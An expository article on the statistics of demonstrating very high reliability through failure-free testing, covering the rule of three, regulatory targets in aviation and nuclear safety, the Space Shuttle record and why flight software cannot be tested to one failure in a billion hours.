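# Statistical limits on proving very high reliability by testing and operating experience

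## Failure rates, exposure and the levels of reliability that are asked for

The simplest way to measure a system's failure rate is to run it, or many copies of it, count the failures and divide by the amount of use. This works well for light bulbs and car batteries, which fail often enough to count. But testing usually produces no failures in systems that must almost never fail, such as flight controls or the equipment that shuts down a nuclear reactor. A record without failures only puts an upper bound on the failure rate, which falls as the amount of testing or use grows. Research on safety-critical software that developed in the 1980s and 1990s examines whether this bound can fall far enough to demonstrate the required reliability. The same reasoning applies to self-driving cars and to AI models that answer billions of queries.

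### Failures and how to count them

A failure is an occasion when a system does not do what it should. Someone has to decide beforehand which failures to count. A car that stalls at a traffic light and a car whose brakes give out have both failed, but they would not normally be counted together.

Exposure is the amount of use over which someone looked for failures, measured in miles for a car or trips for a lift. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. A lift that sticks on average twice in 100,000 trips has a failure rate of 2 in 100,000 per trip. The rate is a long-run average, so any particular stretch of use can have more or fewer failures than the average. That lift has about an 80% chance of making its next 10,000 trips without sticking.

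Some equipment, such as a smoke alarm, has to act only when something else goes wrong, so its hours in service are a poor guide to its reliability. Engineers instead use the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a system fails to act when called on. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the emergency shutdown system of a reactor as an example. They also point out that choosing a unit takes judgment even for systems that run continuously. Flight control software is most likely to cause an accident at take-off or landing, so a rate per flight may describe the danger better than a rate per hour.

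A system's operational profile is the set of situations it meets in real use and how often each occurs. Two cars of the same model will have different rates of battery failure if one does short school runs in a cold town and the other cruises on motorways. Littlewood (2000) notes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that people speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment. The same operating system can fail much more often at one site than at another.

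### Why an unchanging program can fail unpredictably

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli argue that software can be given a failure rate because its inputs arrive in no predictable order. The obvious objection is that a program does not wear out. Any mistakes it contains were there on the first day, and given the same input in the same state it does the same thing. Butler and Finelli accept that a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, and that to that extent it is meaningless to talk about its reliability.

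Suppose a booking program crashes whenever a surname contains an apostrophe. The fault is deterministic, since the program will crash every time Mr O'Brien rings, but the clerk does not know when the next such caller will ring. If one caller in 200 has such a name, each booking carries a 1-in-200 chance of a crash. In a country where one caller in 20,000 does, the same code would have a failure rate 100 times lower.

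Littlewood thinks the usual vocabulary has misled people about software failures. Engineers call hardware failures "random" and software failures "systematic", which suggests that only hardware failures need probabilities. "Systematic" means that a fault causes a failure whenever the triggering circumstances arise, but when they will arise is as uncertain as when a bearing will seize. Even this deterministic behavior can be hard to see in practice, because some software failures depend on what other programs on the same computer are doing.

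The difference between wear and design mistakes does matter for duplication. A worn bearing stops one machine while the one beside it keeps running. A design fault is present in every copy of a system, so two computers running the booking program will both fail on O'Brien. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance for its inspectors, concludes that simple duplication protects well against random hardware failures but gives only limited help against software faults, because each copy may see the same input values. Replacing the software with circuitry does not get rid of design faults either. Littlewood and Strigini argue that mistakes come with complexity, and hardware that did the same job would be about as complex.

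Physical things also tend to behave smoothly. A bridge that carries ten tonnes will carry nine, so an engineer who sees it hold a load beyond its working limit can infer a great deal about lighter traffic. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software failures instead come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events, not from too much of some identifiable stress. A program that handles the values 10 and 8 correctly may fail on 9. Without a scale of severity to test along, the tester has to sample inputs and count failures.

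### From one input to a whole flight

Butler and Finelli give the counting a simple mathematical form. Let p be the chance that the program fails on any one input, and suppose that p stays constant. The chance of getting through one input safely is 1 − p. If the inputs are independent of one another, the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

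P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For the booking program, p is 1/200, so the chance of at least one crash in 200 bookings is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. The chance of no crash is still about 37%, even though the program crashes once per 200 bookings on average.

Control software reads its sensors and computes a response over and over, typically 10 to 100 times a second, so it is more natural to count time than inputs. If the program takes K inputs per unit of time, it takes Kt inputs in time t. When p is small and the number of inputs large, the binomial formula above is almost exactly equal to an exponential one:

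P = 1 − exp(−Kpt) = 1 − exp(−rate × t)

The failure rate is K × p, where K is the number of inputs per unit of time and p is the chance of failure on each input. When rate × t is small, P, the chance of a failure within time t, is very nearly rate × t, so people who work with rare failures can often just multiply. A rate of one in a million per hour gives a chance of about one in 100,000 over ten hours.

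The formulas can also convert a reliability requirement for a flight into one for the code. Butler and Finelli consider a system that reads 10 inputs a second and is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a 10-hour flight. It processes 360,000 inputs during the flight, so p, the probability of failure per input, can be no more than 2.78 × 10^−15.

Both formulas rest on assumptions that fit real use imperfectly. Readings taken a tenth of a second apart are very similar, so they are hardly independent draws. If p changes during a flight, as it may between cruise and landing, the tester has to estimate a curve instead of a single number, which takes even more testing than the simple model requires.

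### How much reliability regulators ask for

Butler and Finelli describe a system as having low reliability if its failure rate is above one in 1,000 per hour, moderate reliability if the rate is between one in 1,000 and one in 10 million per hour, and ultrareliability if it is below one in 10 million per hour. They note that the required probability of failure for life-critical systems has historically been between one in 10 million and one in a billion for missions of one to ten hours.

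The best-known figure in this range comes from civil aviation. In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration sets out acceptable ways for a manufacturer to show that an airliner's systems are safe enough. It works with "failure conditions", meaning the effects that failures or errors have on the aircraft and the people in it, and it ties the permitted probability to the severity. A major failure condition, one that significantly reduces safety margins, may occur with an average probability of about one in 100,000 per flight hour. For a hazardous one the limit is about one in 10 million. A catastrophic one, which would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft, must stay at or below the order of one in a billion. (The FAA's own term "exposure time" has a different sense from exposure here: it is the interval between one moment when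 a part is known to work and the next.)

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from rough estimates, which the FAA recounts in an appendix. While certifying Concorde in the 1960s, the British aviation authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. New systems should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check that total proved onerous, so the authority assumed that there were at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total, or one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982, and the values have not changed since.

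At a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years at about 10%. The exponential formula reproduces this. If each aircraft flies some 3,300 hours a year, roughly nine hours a day, the fleet accumulates about 100 million hours, so rate × t is 0.1 and 1 − exp(−0.1) is 9.5%. Littlewood and Strigini consider the requirement reasonable because the system in question is only one of many on board. With 100 failure conditions each exactly at the limit, the same fleet would have about ten catastrophic failures on average. The FAA does not treat these limits as accident-rate goals, and it does not rely on them alone. It also forbids any design in which a single failure is catastrophic, and it regards the record of aircraft built under both rules as acceptable.

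Littlewood and Strigini note that the billion-hour requirement excludes software faults, and the FAA applies its numerical requirements only to hazards that are "statistically controllable". For complex systems, which nobody can test exhaustively, the agency accepts a disciplined process of specification, review and checking, more rigorous where the consequences of failure are worse. Littlewood quotes the 1992 industry standard for airborne software, whose drafters set no numerical requirement because they did not have enough confidence in the results of any available method. Littlewood and Strigini consider the exemption unreasonable and argue that engineers who treat every other risk on the aircraft quantitatively should do the same for software.

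Nuclear regulators, by contrast, limit the reliability that anyone may claim. ONR considers a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000 the best that an operator can justifiably claim for any single computer-based safety system with current techniques, though it accepts that better techniques could lower the figure. Eleven regulators and technical bodies from nine countries take a similar position in the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026). They agree to treat claims below 1 in 10,000 with "extreme caution" and hold that current techniques cannot demonstrate ultra-high software reliability.

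ONR applies the same number per year to control systems that run continuously, which means 1 dangerous failure in 10,000 years. That is about 1 in 90 million per hour, well within the range that Butler and Finelli call ultrareliable. ONR does not expect statistical testing to support such a claim, because it considers the technique applicable only to systems that act on demand. The case for these systems has to rest mainly on the quality of the development and on independent checking of the product.

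Road traffic provides a benchmark based on experience rather than a set requirement. On US roads, a little over one person dies for every 100 million vehicle miles. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, that is roughly one death in three million hours of driving, some 300 times the rate that the FAA allows for a single catastrophic failure condition. The road figure includes crashes involving drunk drivers, bad weather and old cars, and it counts deaths rather than failure conditions, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

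| System or activity | Level | Per | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic failure condition on an airliner (FAA) | 1 in 1 billion | flight hour | Design requirement |
| Hazardous failure condition on an airliner (FAA) | 1 in 10 million | flight hour | Design requirement |
| Safety-critical processor for urban trains (Littlewood and Strigini) | 1 in 1 trillion | hour | Design requirement |
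| US air traffic control computer, 1990s (Littlewood and Strigini) | 3 seconds' downtime | year | Design requirement |
| Primary protection system, Sizewell B reactor (Littlewood) | 1 in 1,000 | demand | Accepted claim |
| Any single computer-based nuclear safety system, UK (ONR) | 1 in 10,000 | demand | Best claim allowed |
| Human driving, United States | a little over 1 death | 100 million miles | Observed average |

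### Achieving a level and demonstrating it

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish between deciding how dependable a system must be, building it to be that dependable, and gaining confidence that it is. They are pessimistic about the last. A program can meet a target of one in a billion without anyone being able to know it, and flight software in particular cannot go through enough test hours before certification to show whether it does.

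Evidence for a reliability claim sometimes comes later, from operation. Littlewood accepts that the service records of recent civil aircraft have borne out their makers' advance claims, and he counts this as evidence that competent engineers can judge reliability well. But he also points to the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up on its first flight in 1996 although its engineers were no less competent. He argues that learning from the record that a system was reliable is very different from being entitled to say so before anyone depends on it.

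The software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. The assessors had evidence from the development process, extensive testing and a very large automated analysis of the code. But the analysis had not worked on some of the more complex code, and the tests did not statistically represent the demands that the system would meet in operation. According to Littlewood, the experts agreed that all this supported a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands and no better. A second look at the safety case for the whole plant showed that this figure was acceptable. The assessors lowered the claim because the evidence could not support the original one, not because anyone had found that the software failed more often than its designers intended.

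## What a record without failures proves

A lift that has made 100 trips without sticking may be excellent, or it may be mediocre and lucky. Luck becomes a less plausible explanation as the record without failures grows. The formula for the probability of getting through n inputs safely gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible given the record.

### Deriving the bound

Call each use of a system a trial, whether it is a flight, a booking or an operation on a patient. If the failure rate is p per trial and the trials are independent, a run of n trials without a failure has probability (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. An assessor with a clean record can therefore reject every value of p that would have made the record a very unlikely piece of luck. By convention "very unlikely" means a probability below 5%, so the highest rate that the assessor cannot reject satisfies

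(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n × p is about 3. The zero-failure bound after n clean trials is therefore about 3/n, and showing that a rate is below p takes about 3/p clean trials. The same rule holds for exposure in hours or miles, because solving exp(−rate × t) = 0.05 gives a rate of about 3/t.

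The booking program crashes for one caller in 200. After 300 clean bookings, the upper bound on its crash rate is 1%, twice the true rate. A program with that crash rate has a 22% chance of completing 300 bookings without a crash. The clerk would need about 600 clean bookings to reject a rate of one in 200.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, credit it to a 1981 note by Louis and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper in a medical journal, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Hanley and Lippman-Hand had in mind cases such as a surgeon with a perfect record or an airline that has never had a fatality. One of their examples concerns a new contrast agent, which radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 patients out of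 10,000. The first 167 patients to receive the new one had no such reaction, so the bound on its risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the known risk of the old agent. The old agent would have had a 78% chance of causing no serious reactions in 167 patients.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule of three (3/n) whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero, and recommended it for more than 30 patients. For shorter records, the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is easy enough to calculate. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, uses this formula for a check that wrongly admitted none of 20 components, and gets a bound of 13.9%, compared with 15% by the rule of three. The result counts as "safety confirmed" under the protocol only because its designers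 had already set a tolerance of 20%. The exact bound and the rule converge quickly as n grows. According to *R-BED* (2026), another framework for AI evaluation, it takes 29 clean trials to show a rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, compared with 30, 300 and 3,000 by the rule.

Choosing 5% makes this a bound at 95% confidence. A stricter assessor can use 1% (99% confidence), which replaces the 3 with 4.6, and a more lenient one can use 50%, which replaces it with 0.7. *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's RAND study of how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability, notes that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. At that level, a component that only just misses its target has an almost even chance of passing.

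| Clean trials | Bound at 50% confidence | Bound at 95% confidence | Bound at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 145 | 1 in 34 | 1 in 22 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 650 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 220,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1.4 billion | 1 in 330 million | 1 in 220 million |

The upper bound on the failure probability is inversely proportional to the number of trials without a failure, so a bound ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about 54% more trials.

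### Records with a few failures

The same reasoning covers a record with failures in it. The assessor now looks for the rate at which so few failures, or fewer, would have had only a 5% chance. If m is the expected number of failures over the whole record, the chance of none is exp(−m) and the chance of exactly one is m × exp(−m). With one recorded failure the assessor solves

(1 + m) × exp(−m) = 0.05

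which gives m = 4.7, so the bound is 4.7/n. Each further failure adds another term to the bracket, and the numerator rises to 6.3 for two failures and 7.8 for three. Kalra and Paddock give the general formula for k failures.

A single failure in 3,000 trials therefore moves the bound from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. The bound is 4.7 times the observed rate after one failure, 2.6 times after three and 1.7 times after ten. An assessor needs failures to estimate the rate precisely, which is one reason very reliable systems are so hard to measure.

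Extending a test after a failure raises the chance that a system passes when it shouldn't. Suppose a tester plans 3,000 trials without failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, sees one failure, and continues to 4,744 trials, the number at which a test planned to allow one failure would support the same claim. A system whose rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 can then pass either by having no failures in the first 3,000 trials or by having one there and none in the remaining 1,744. Its chance of passing is 7.6% instead of the intended 5%. To keep it at 5%, the tester has to decide the number of trials and the number of permitted failures before starting.

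### What "95% confidence" means

Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, describe a hospital that starts to put low-risk heart patients in ordinary beds without monitors. After 100 patients nobody has come to harm, and the upper bound on the risk is 3%. They explain that if the risk were as high as 3%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no harm in 100 patients. This is the probability of the record given the risk, so it does not follow that there is only a 5% chance that the risk exceeds 3%, or a 95% chance that the policy is safe.

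Kalra and Paddock explain the bound in terms of the procedure. Before testing, the bound is a random quantity, and a tester who uses the method repeatedly will get a bound above the true rate at least 95% of the time. After testing, the bound is a fixed number, and the true rate either lies below it or does not. Statisticians therefore call the 95% a confidence level rather than a probability.

The probability that a program is faulty after passing a test can depend heavily on the quality of the programs that went into the test. If 900 of 1,000 programs fail on average once in 1,000 trials and the other 100 never fail, about 45 of the faulty programs will pass 3,000 trials by luck, along with all 100 good ones, so 31% of the programs that pass are faulty. If only 100 of the 1,000 are faulty, about five of them pass, and they make up 0.6% of the programs that pass. The test and the confidence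 level are the same in both cases, so anyone who wants a probability that a system is safe has to bring in a belief about the quality of the programs before the test, as Bayesian methods do.

Quigley and colleagues point out that the bound describes a worst case and that the most likely risk is much closer to zero. For comparing treatments, they propose 0.4/n as an estimate when no events have occurred. In one of their examples, a hospital estimates the risk of a serious feeding-tube error at 0.4%, changes its procedure, and then inserts 125 tubes without a known complication. The rule of three gives a bound of 2.4%, which doesn't help the hospital decide whether the change worked. Their formula gives 0.32%, which they take to suggest that the risk has fallen. But if the risk were still 0.4%, the hospital would have had a 61% chance of 125 clean insertions. The new estimate is lower mostly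 because the formula gives 0.32% for any clean record of that length.

Treating the bound as an estimate can also mislead in the other direction. Winkler and colleagues describe the newborn daughter of one of them, who was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program for rare genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. If a doctor took the bound on false alarms, about 1 in 4,300, as the actual rate, false positives would outnumber true ones by more than 50 to one, and the doctor would put the baby's chance of having the disorder at about 2%. With a false-alarm rate of zero, the chance would be 100%. Winkler and colleagues estimated it at about 5%, drawing on what experts knew about the test beforehand. Using a high figure for false alarms here makes a sick baby more likely to go untreated, even though it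 looks cautious.

### How often good systems miss the mark

The 5% limit protects the public from bad systems, but developers also worry that a good system will fail the test. Suppose the requirement is a failure rate below p, and the test is 3/p trials without a failure. A system with a true rate of p/3 averages one failure in that many trials, so its chance of passing is exp(−1), or 37%. A system with a rate of p/10 averages 0.3 failures and passes 74% of the time. Even a system with a rate of p/30 has about a 10% chance of failing the test.

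Allowing a few failures helps, but the test must be longer. In each row of this table, a system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the test.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if 3 times better than required | Chance of passing if 10 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/p | 37% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7/p | 53% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.3/p | 65% | 97% |
| 3 | 7.8/p | 74% | 99% |

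A developer who expects a system to be only slightly more reliable than required has to plan for many more trials than the rule of three suggests. The zero-failure test is the shortest that can support the claim, so it is attractive when each trial is expensive, but it rejects more good systems than longer tests that allow some failures. Failing it is therefore weak evidence that a system misses its target.

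### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without the loss of a vehicle when *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among NASA's managers. At the managers' figure, he wrote, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

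Before the accident, the flight record was consistent with both the engineers' and the managers' estimates. The upper bound on the risk after 24 flights without a loss is 12%, or about one loss in every nine flights. A Shuttle with the engineers' risk of 1 in 100 would have had a 79% chance of completing those flights safely, and one with the managers' risk of 1 in 100,000 would almost certainly have done so. To demonstrate the managers' figure from flights alone, NASA would have needed 300,000 flights without a loss.

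Feynman accepted that flights could not confirm such a small risk, since they would produce only a string of successes. But he thought a much larger risk would show up as troubles and near failures, and he looked for such evidence. The range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, or 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 might be fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets were unmanned and that the probability of success on a manned mission was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

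The main engines had a longer record, with perhaps 16 serious failures in about 250,000 seconds of running, much of it on test stands. Thirteen came in the first half of that time and three in the second, after the engineers had fixed many of the early problems. Feynman guessed that at least one more surprise would come in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so he put the risk from unknown problems alone at 1 in 500 per engine per mission. His estimate is lower than a strict count would give because he assumed that most of the fixes had worked. The three failures in the second 125,000 seconds give an observed rate of about 1 in 80 per mission and an upper bound of about 1 in 32.

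Over the whole program, two of 135 shuttle missions ended in loss, or about 1.5%, according to the online magazine Big Think, which also describes a third flight, STS-27, that was nearly lost after damage to its heat shield. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. NASA's safety office later concluded that the early flights had been riskier still. According to the space news site collectSPACE, its study put the chance of a catastrophic accident at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which was *Challenger*. Those figures come from a model, not a count of losses. If they are right, the program had only a 7% chance of reaching its 25th flight without a loss, and the true risk was close to the top of the range that the clean record allowed.

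The flight record was clean only because it counted nothing but lost vehicles. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traced the loss to a joint in the right booster rocket, where hot gas destroyed the O-rings, the seals that should have contained it. O-rings had eroded on earlier flights, and on some of those flights gas had leaked past them. The design did not allow for any erosion, so the joint failed on each of these flights, though the mission did not. But NASA took the safe return of those flights as evidence that erosion was acceptable. According to the Rogers Commission, NASA and the booster's manufacturer at first did not see that the joint was faulty, then did not repair it once they knew, and finally accepted the danger as part of flying.

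On one earlier flight, the erosion had reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in an experiment, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge with a beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked. Nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so officials could not say that it would stop at a third next time.

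By counting flights with eroded seals, NASA could have estimated the rate of seal erosion instead of only bounding the rate of an accident that had not yet happened. But estimating how often erosion would destroy a Shuttle would still have required understanding the erosion. NASA had only a formula fitted to scattered data, and Feynman noted that erosion twice as deep as the formula predicted was well within the scatter.

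He found the same change of definition in the engines. The FAA counts a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. NASA had found cracks in many blades, but it came to count only a complete break as a failure, so it could claim that no engine had yet failed. *Columbia*, the second Shuttle to be lost, had a similar history. Pieces of insulating foam had struck Shuttles at launch for years before one fatally damaged *Columbia*'s wing in 2003. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a volume of NASA history, describes how the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained both accidents by "the normalization of deviance", in which people gradually come to regard an anomaly as normal.

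## Why flight software cannot be tested to one failure in a billion hours

NASA could never have flown the Shuttle 300,000 times to confirm its managers' figure. Flight software is much cheaper to run, since a computer on a bench can process sensor readings day and night. Butler and Finelli calculated how long such a test would take for a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a 10-hour flight.

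### Life testing

In a life test, engineers run copies of a product under real operating conditions and record when each copy fails, without examining how it works inside. If a product just meets a requirement of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over 10 hours, a single copy would run for 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testing more copies at once shortens the wait in proportion.

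| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli think that a tester could rarely afford more than 10 copies, because fault-tolerant flight computers are so expensive.

Even these times are too short to reliably tell a good system, with one failure in 10 billion hours, from a system that fails ten times as often. If the test ends at the first failure and the good system has only a 5% chance of rejection, the bad one has a better than even chance of passing. Cutting that chance to about 1% means running the test until the third failure, which would take 342 years on average for the good system with 10,000 copies. The tester could stop once the copies had run for 8.2 billion hours in total with fewer than three failures, but that would still take about 93 years.

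The FAA's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours allows ten times as many failures per hour, but by the rule of three, demonstrating it would still take 3 billion hours without a failure, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Airline service does not supply enough hours either. If a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flew 100 million hours without a catastrophic software failure before retirement, the upper bound on the failure rate would be one in 33 million hours.

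### Predicting reliability from successive fixes

Programmers normally fix the cause of each failure they see in testing, so the program keeps improving. To apply a reliability growth model, the tester records how long the program ran before each failure, fits a curve to the improvement, and uses the curve to estimate the failure rate of the latest version without testing that version from scratch.

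Butler and Finelli tried the method on data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who had measured the failure rates of six programs as they removed bugs one by one. For the program called A1, the probability of failure per input in six successive versions was 0.98, 0.11, 0.0026, 0.0021, 0.0012 and 0.00077. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these numbers:

ln(p) = 0.2358 − 1.415 × i

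Here p is the failure probability per input and i is the version number. Each fix multiplies p by exp(−1.415), or about 0.24, so the program then fails roughly a quarter as often.

The line first drops below 2.78 × 10^−15, the limit per input for a system that reads 10 inputs a second, at i = 24, so the programmers have to remove 23 bugs. In the model, the 23rd bug has a failure rate of 9.38 × 10^−15 per input, so it causes a failure about once in 107 trillion inputs. At a tenth of a second per input, the tester would wait about 340,000 years to see it. Finding the 22 earlier bugs would add about a third to that time. For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

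The method saves little time because testers must still find a last bug that causes failures only slightly more often than the target rate. The model then spares them from testing the final version, which can shorten testing by no more than the factor by which one fix improves the program. For A1, the wait falls from 1.14 million years to 340,000. The most favorable of the six programs improved about 37-fold with each fix, and its testers would still need 45,000 years.

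Butler and Finelli assume that the fitted line still holds at failure rates lower than anyone has measured. For A1 this assumption is optimistic, because most of the improvement came early. The first two fixes cut the failure rate by a factor of 377, and the next three by a factor of only 3.4. The line predicts a failure rate for the sixth version that is about a third of the measured one. At the pace of its last four versions, the program would need about 65 more fixes to reach the target, compared with 18 on the fitted line.

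### Diminishing returns

Littlewood and Strigini found the same slowdown in tests of a military-style command and control system. They used a growth model to estimate the mean time to the next failure after each batch of failures, and compared each estimate with the total running time up to that point.

| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Running time ÷ mean time |
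|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total running time grew almost 12-fold, but the program became less than four times as reliable. This result comes from one program and one model, but Littlewood and Strigini report seeing the pattern consistently.

Testing and fixing a program brings diminishing returns, possibly because the program starts with a finite number of faults, some of which cause failures much more often than others. Testing tends to reveal the frequent ones first. As programmers remove them, the program fails less often, so the next fault takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less.

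The best evidence for this explanation comes from a 1984 article by E. N. Adams in IBM's research journal. In some of the large systems he studied, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A tester who ran 100 copies of the software for a year would have about a 2% chance of seeing any given one of these faults. But 5,000 years is only 44 million hours, so if such a fault could bring down an aircraft, that fault alone would give the software a failure rate about 23 times the FAA's limit.

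Fixes can also introduce new faults, but most reliability growth models assume that every repair succeeds or that occasional setbacks average out. Littlewood and Strigini object that a new fault can be of any size, so after each repair the tester needs a long run without failures to be sure the program is even as good as before. In some large systems, reliability eventually levels off because a further fix is as likely to make the program worse as better. Littlewood and Strigini argue that better growth models would not remove the difficulty, because there are too few failures to learn from.

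### Systems that act rarely

Butler and Finelli do allow an exception for systems that handle few inputs. The expected time to the first failure is the number of inputs in a mission, multiplied by the time it takes to test one input and divided by the permitted probability of failure per mission:

expected test time = R × K × t / P

R is the test time per input, K is the number of inputs per hour, t is the length of the mission in hours and P is the permitted probability of failure. A flight controller handles 360,000 inputs in 10 hours, while a system that acts once a day handles 0.42 on average, so the second system can fail once in 417 million inputs and still meet the requirement. If each test takes a tenth of a second, its first failure should appear after about 1.3 years of testing.

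| How often the system acts | Expected test time at 0.1 seconds per input |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 32 years |
| Once a day | 1.3 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

A 95% bound takes about three times as long, or four years for the once-a-day system. Ten test computers would reduce that to under five months.

Flight control does not qualify, because an aircraft needs its corrections many times a second. Butler and Finelli also warn that the table makes slow systems look easier to test than they are. Designers tend to use all the computing power they have, so a system that acts less often usually does more work each time, and R rises as K falls. An earlier version of their argument, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991), applied the growth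 model for A1 to a system with one input a minute. Even with tests running 1,000 times faster than real time, the last of 17 bugs would take 42 years to find.

The tester must also check each answer, which can take longer than producing it. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes tests of a control algorithm at the UK's defence laboratory. One processor core could run the algorithm about a million times a second, but only 320 times a second when it also checked the answers against a formal specification.

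That was still fast enough to try every possible input to a very small program. Ashmore calculated that a 32-core computer could do this within a day for a program that takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags, which together have 134 million combinations. If the specification and the test equipment are right, such a test leaves no failure rate to estimate. But if the program also took a 32-bit number, the same computer would need about 1.8 million years.

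### Certifying the process

Butler and Finelli saw two options, neither of which appealed to them. Regulators could lower the required reliability to a level that tests can reach, or engineers could stop trying to measure it by experiment. Aviation had already taken the second option for software. Its software standard is published as DO-178 by RTCA, a US organization that drafts aviation standards with industry and regulators, and as ED-12 by EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart.

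DO-178 assigns software to level A if it could contribute to a catastrophic failure condition, level B for a hazardous one, level C for a major one and level D for a minor one. At higher levels, developers must meet more objectives, and people other than the developers must check more of the work. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes the core of the process as writing down what the software must do, connecting its behavior to those requirements, and showing by testing that it meets each of them, including when sensors degrade or equipment fails. The process does not include calculating how often the software will fail.

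The statistics above provide the first argument for this approach, because a regulator cannot accept or reject software based on a numerical requirement that nobody can check. Littlewood and Strigini report a further argument that such a requirement would be more useful in future lawsuits than in protecting current passengers. Engineers had long treated hardware similarly, calculating the risk that parts would break but not the risk that the design was wrong. A great deal of software developed under such standards is in service, which Ashmore takes as evidence that the approach works. The record is imperfect, since flight control software contributed to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

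Littlewood and Strigini reply that a requirement of one failure in a billion hours has to cover design faults as well as broken parts if it comes from an analysis of the risk to the aircraft. Their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, repeats their summary of the DO-178 position, in which regulators require a very low failure probability, cannot establish it, and so accept "some other, insufficient method of certification". They concede that some readers called this summary a caricature.

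Leaving software out of the numbers can also distort the rest of a safety analysis. Ashmore gives the example of a function that software performs with a mechanical backup. The backup fails with probability 1 in 100, and a separate part, which has no backup, fails with probability 1 in 100,000. Analysts often give the software an absurdly low failure probability, such as 10^−31, so the separate part seems to be the only real risk. If the evidence supports only 1 in 100 for the software, and its failures are independent of the backup's, both fail together with probability 1 in 10,000. That is ten times the risk from the separate part, so the software and its backup should get attention first.

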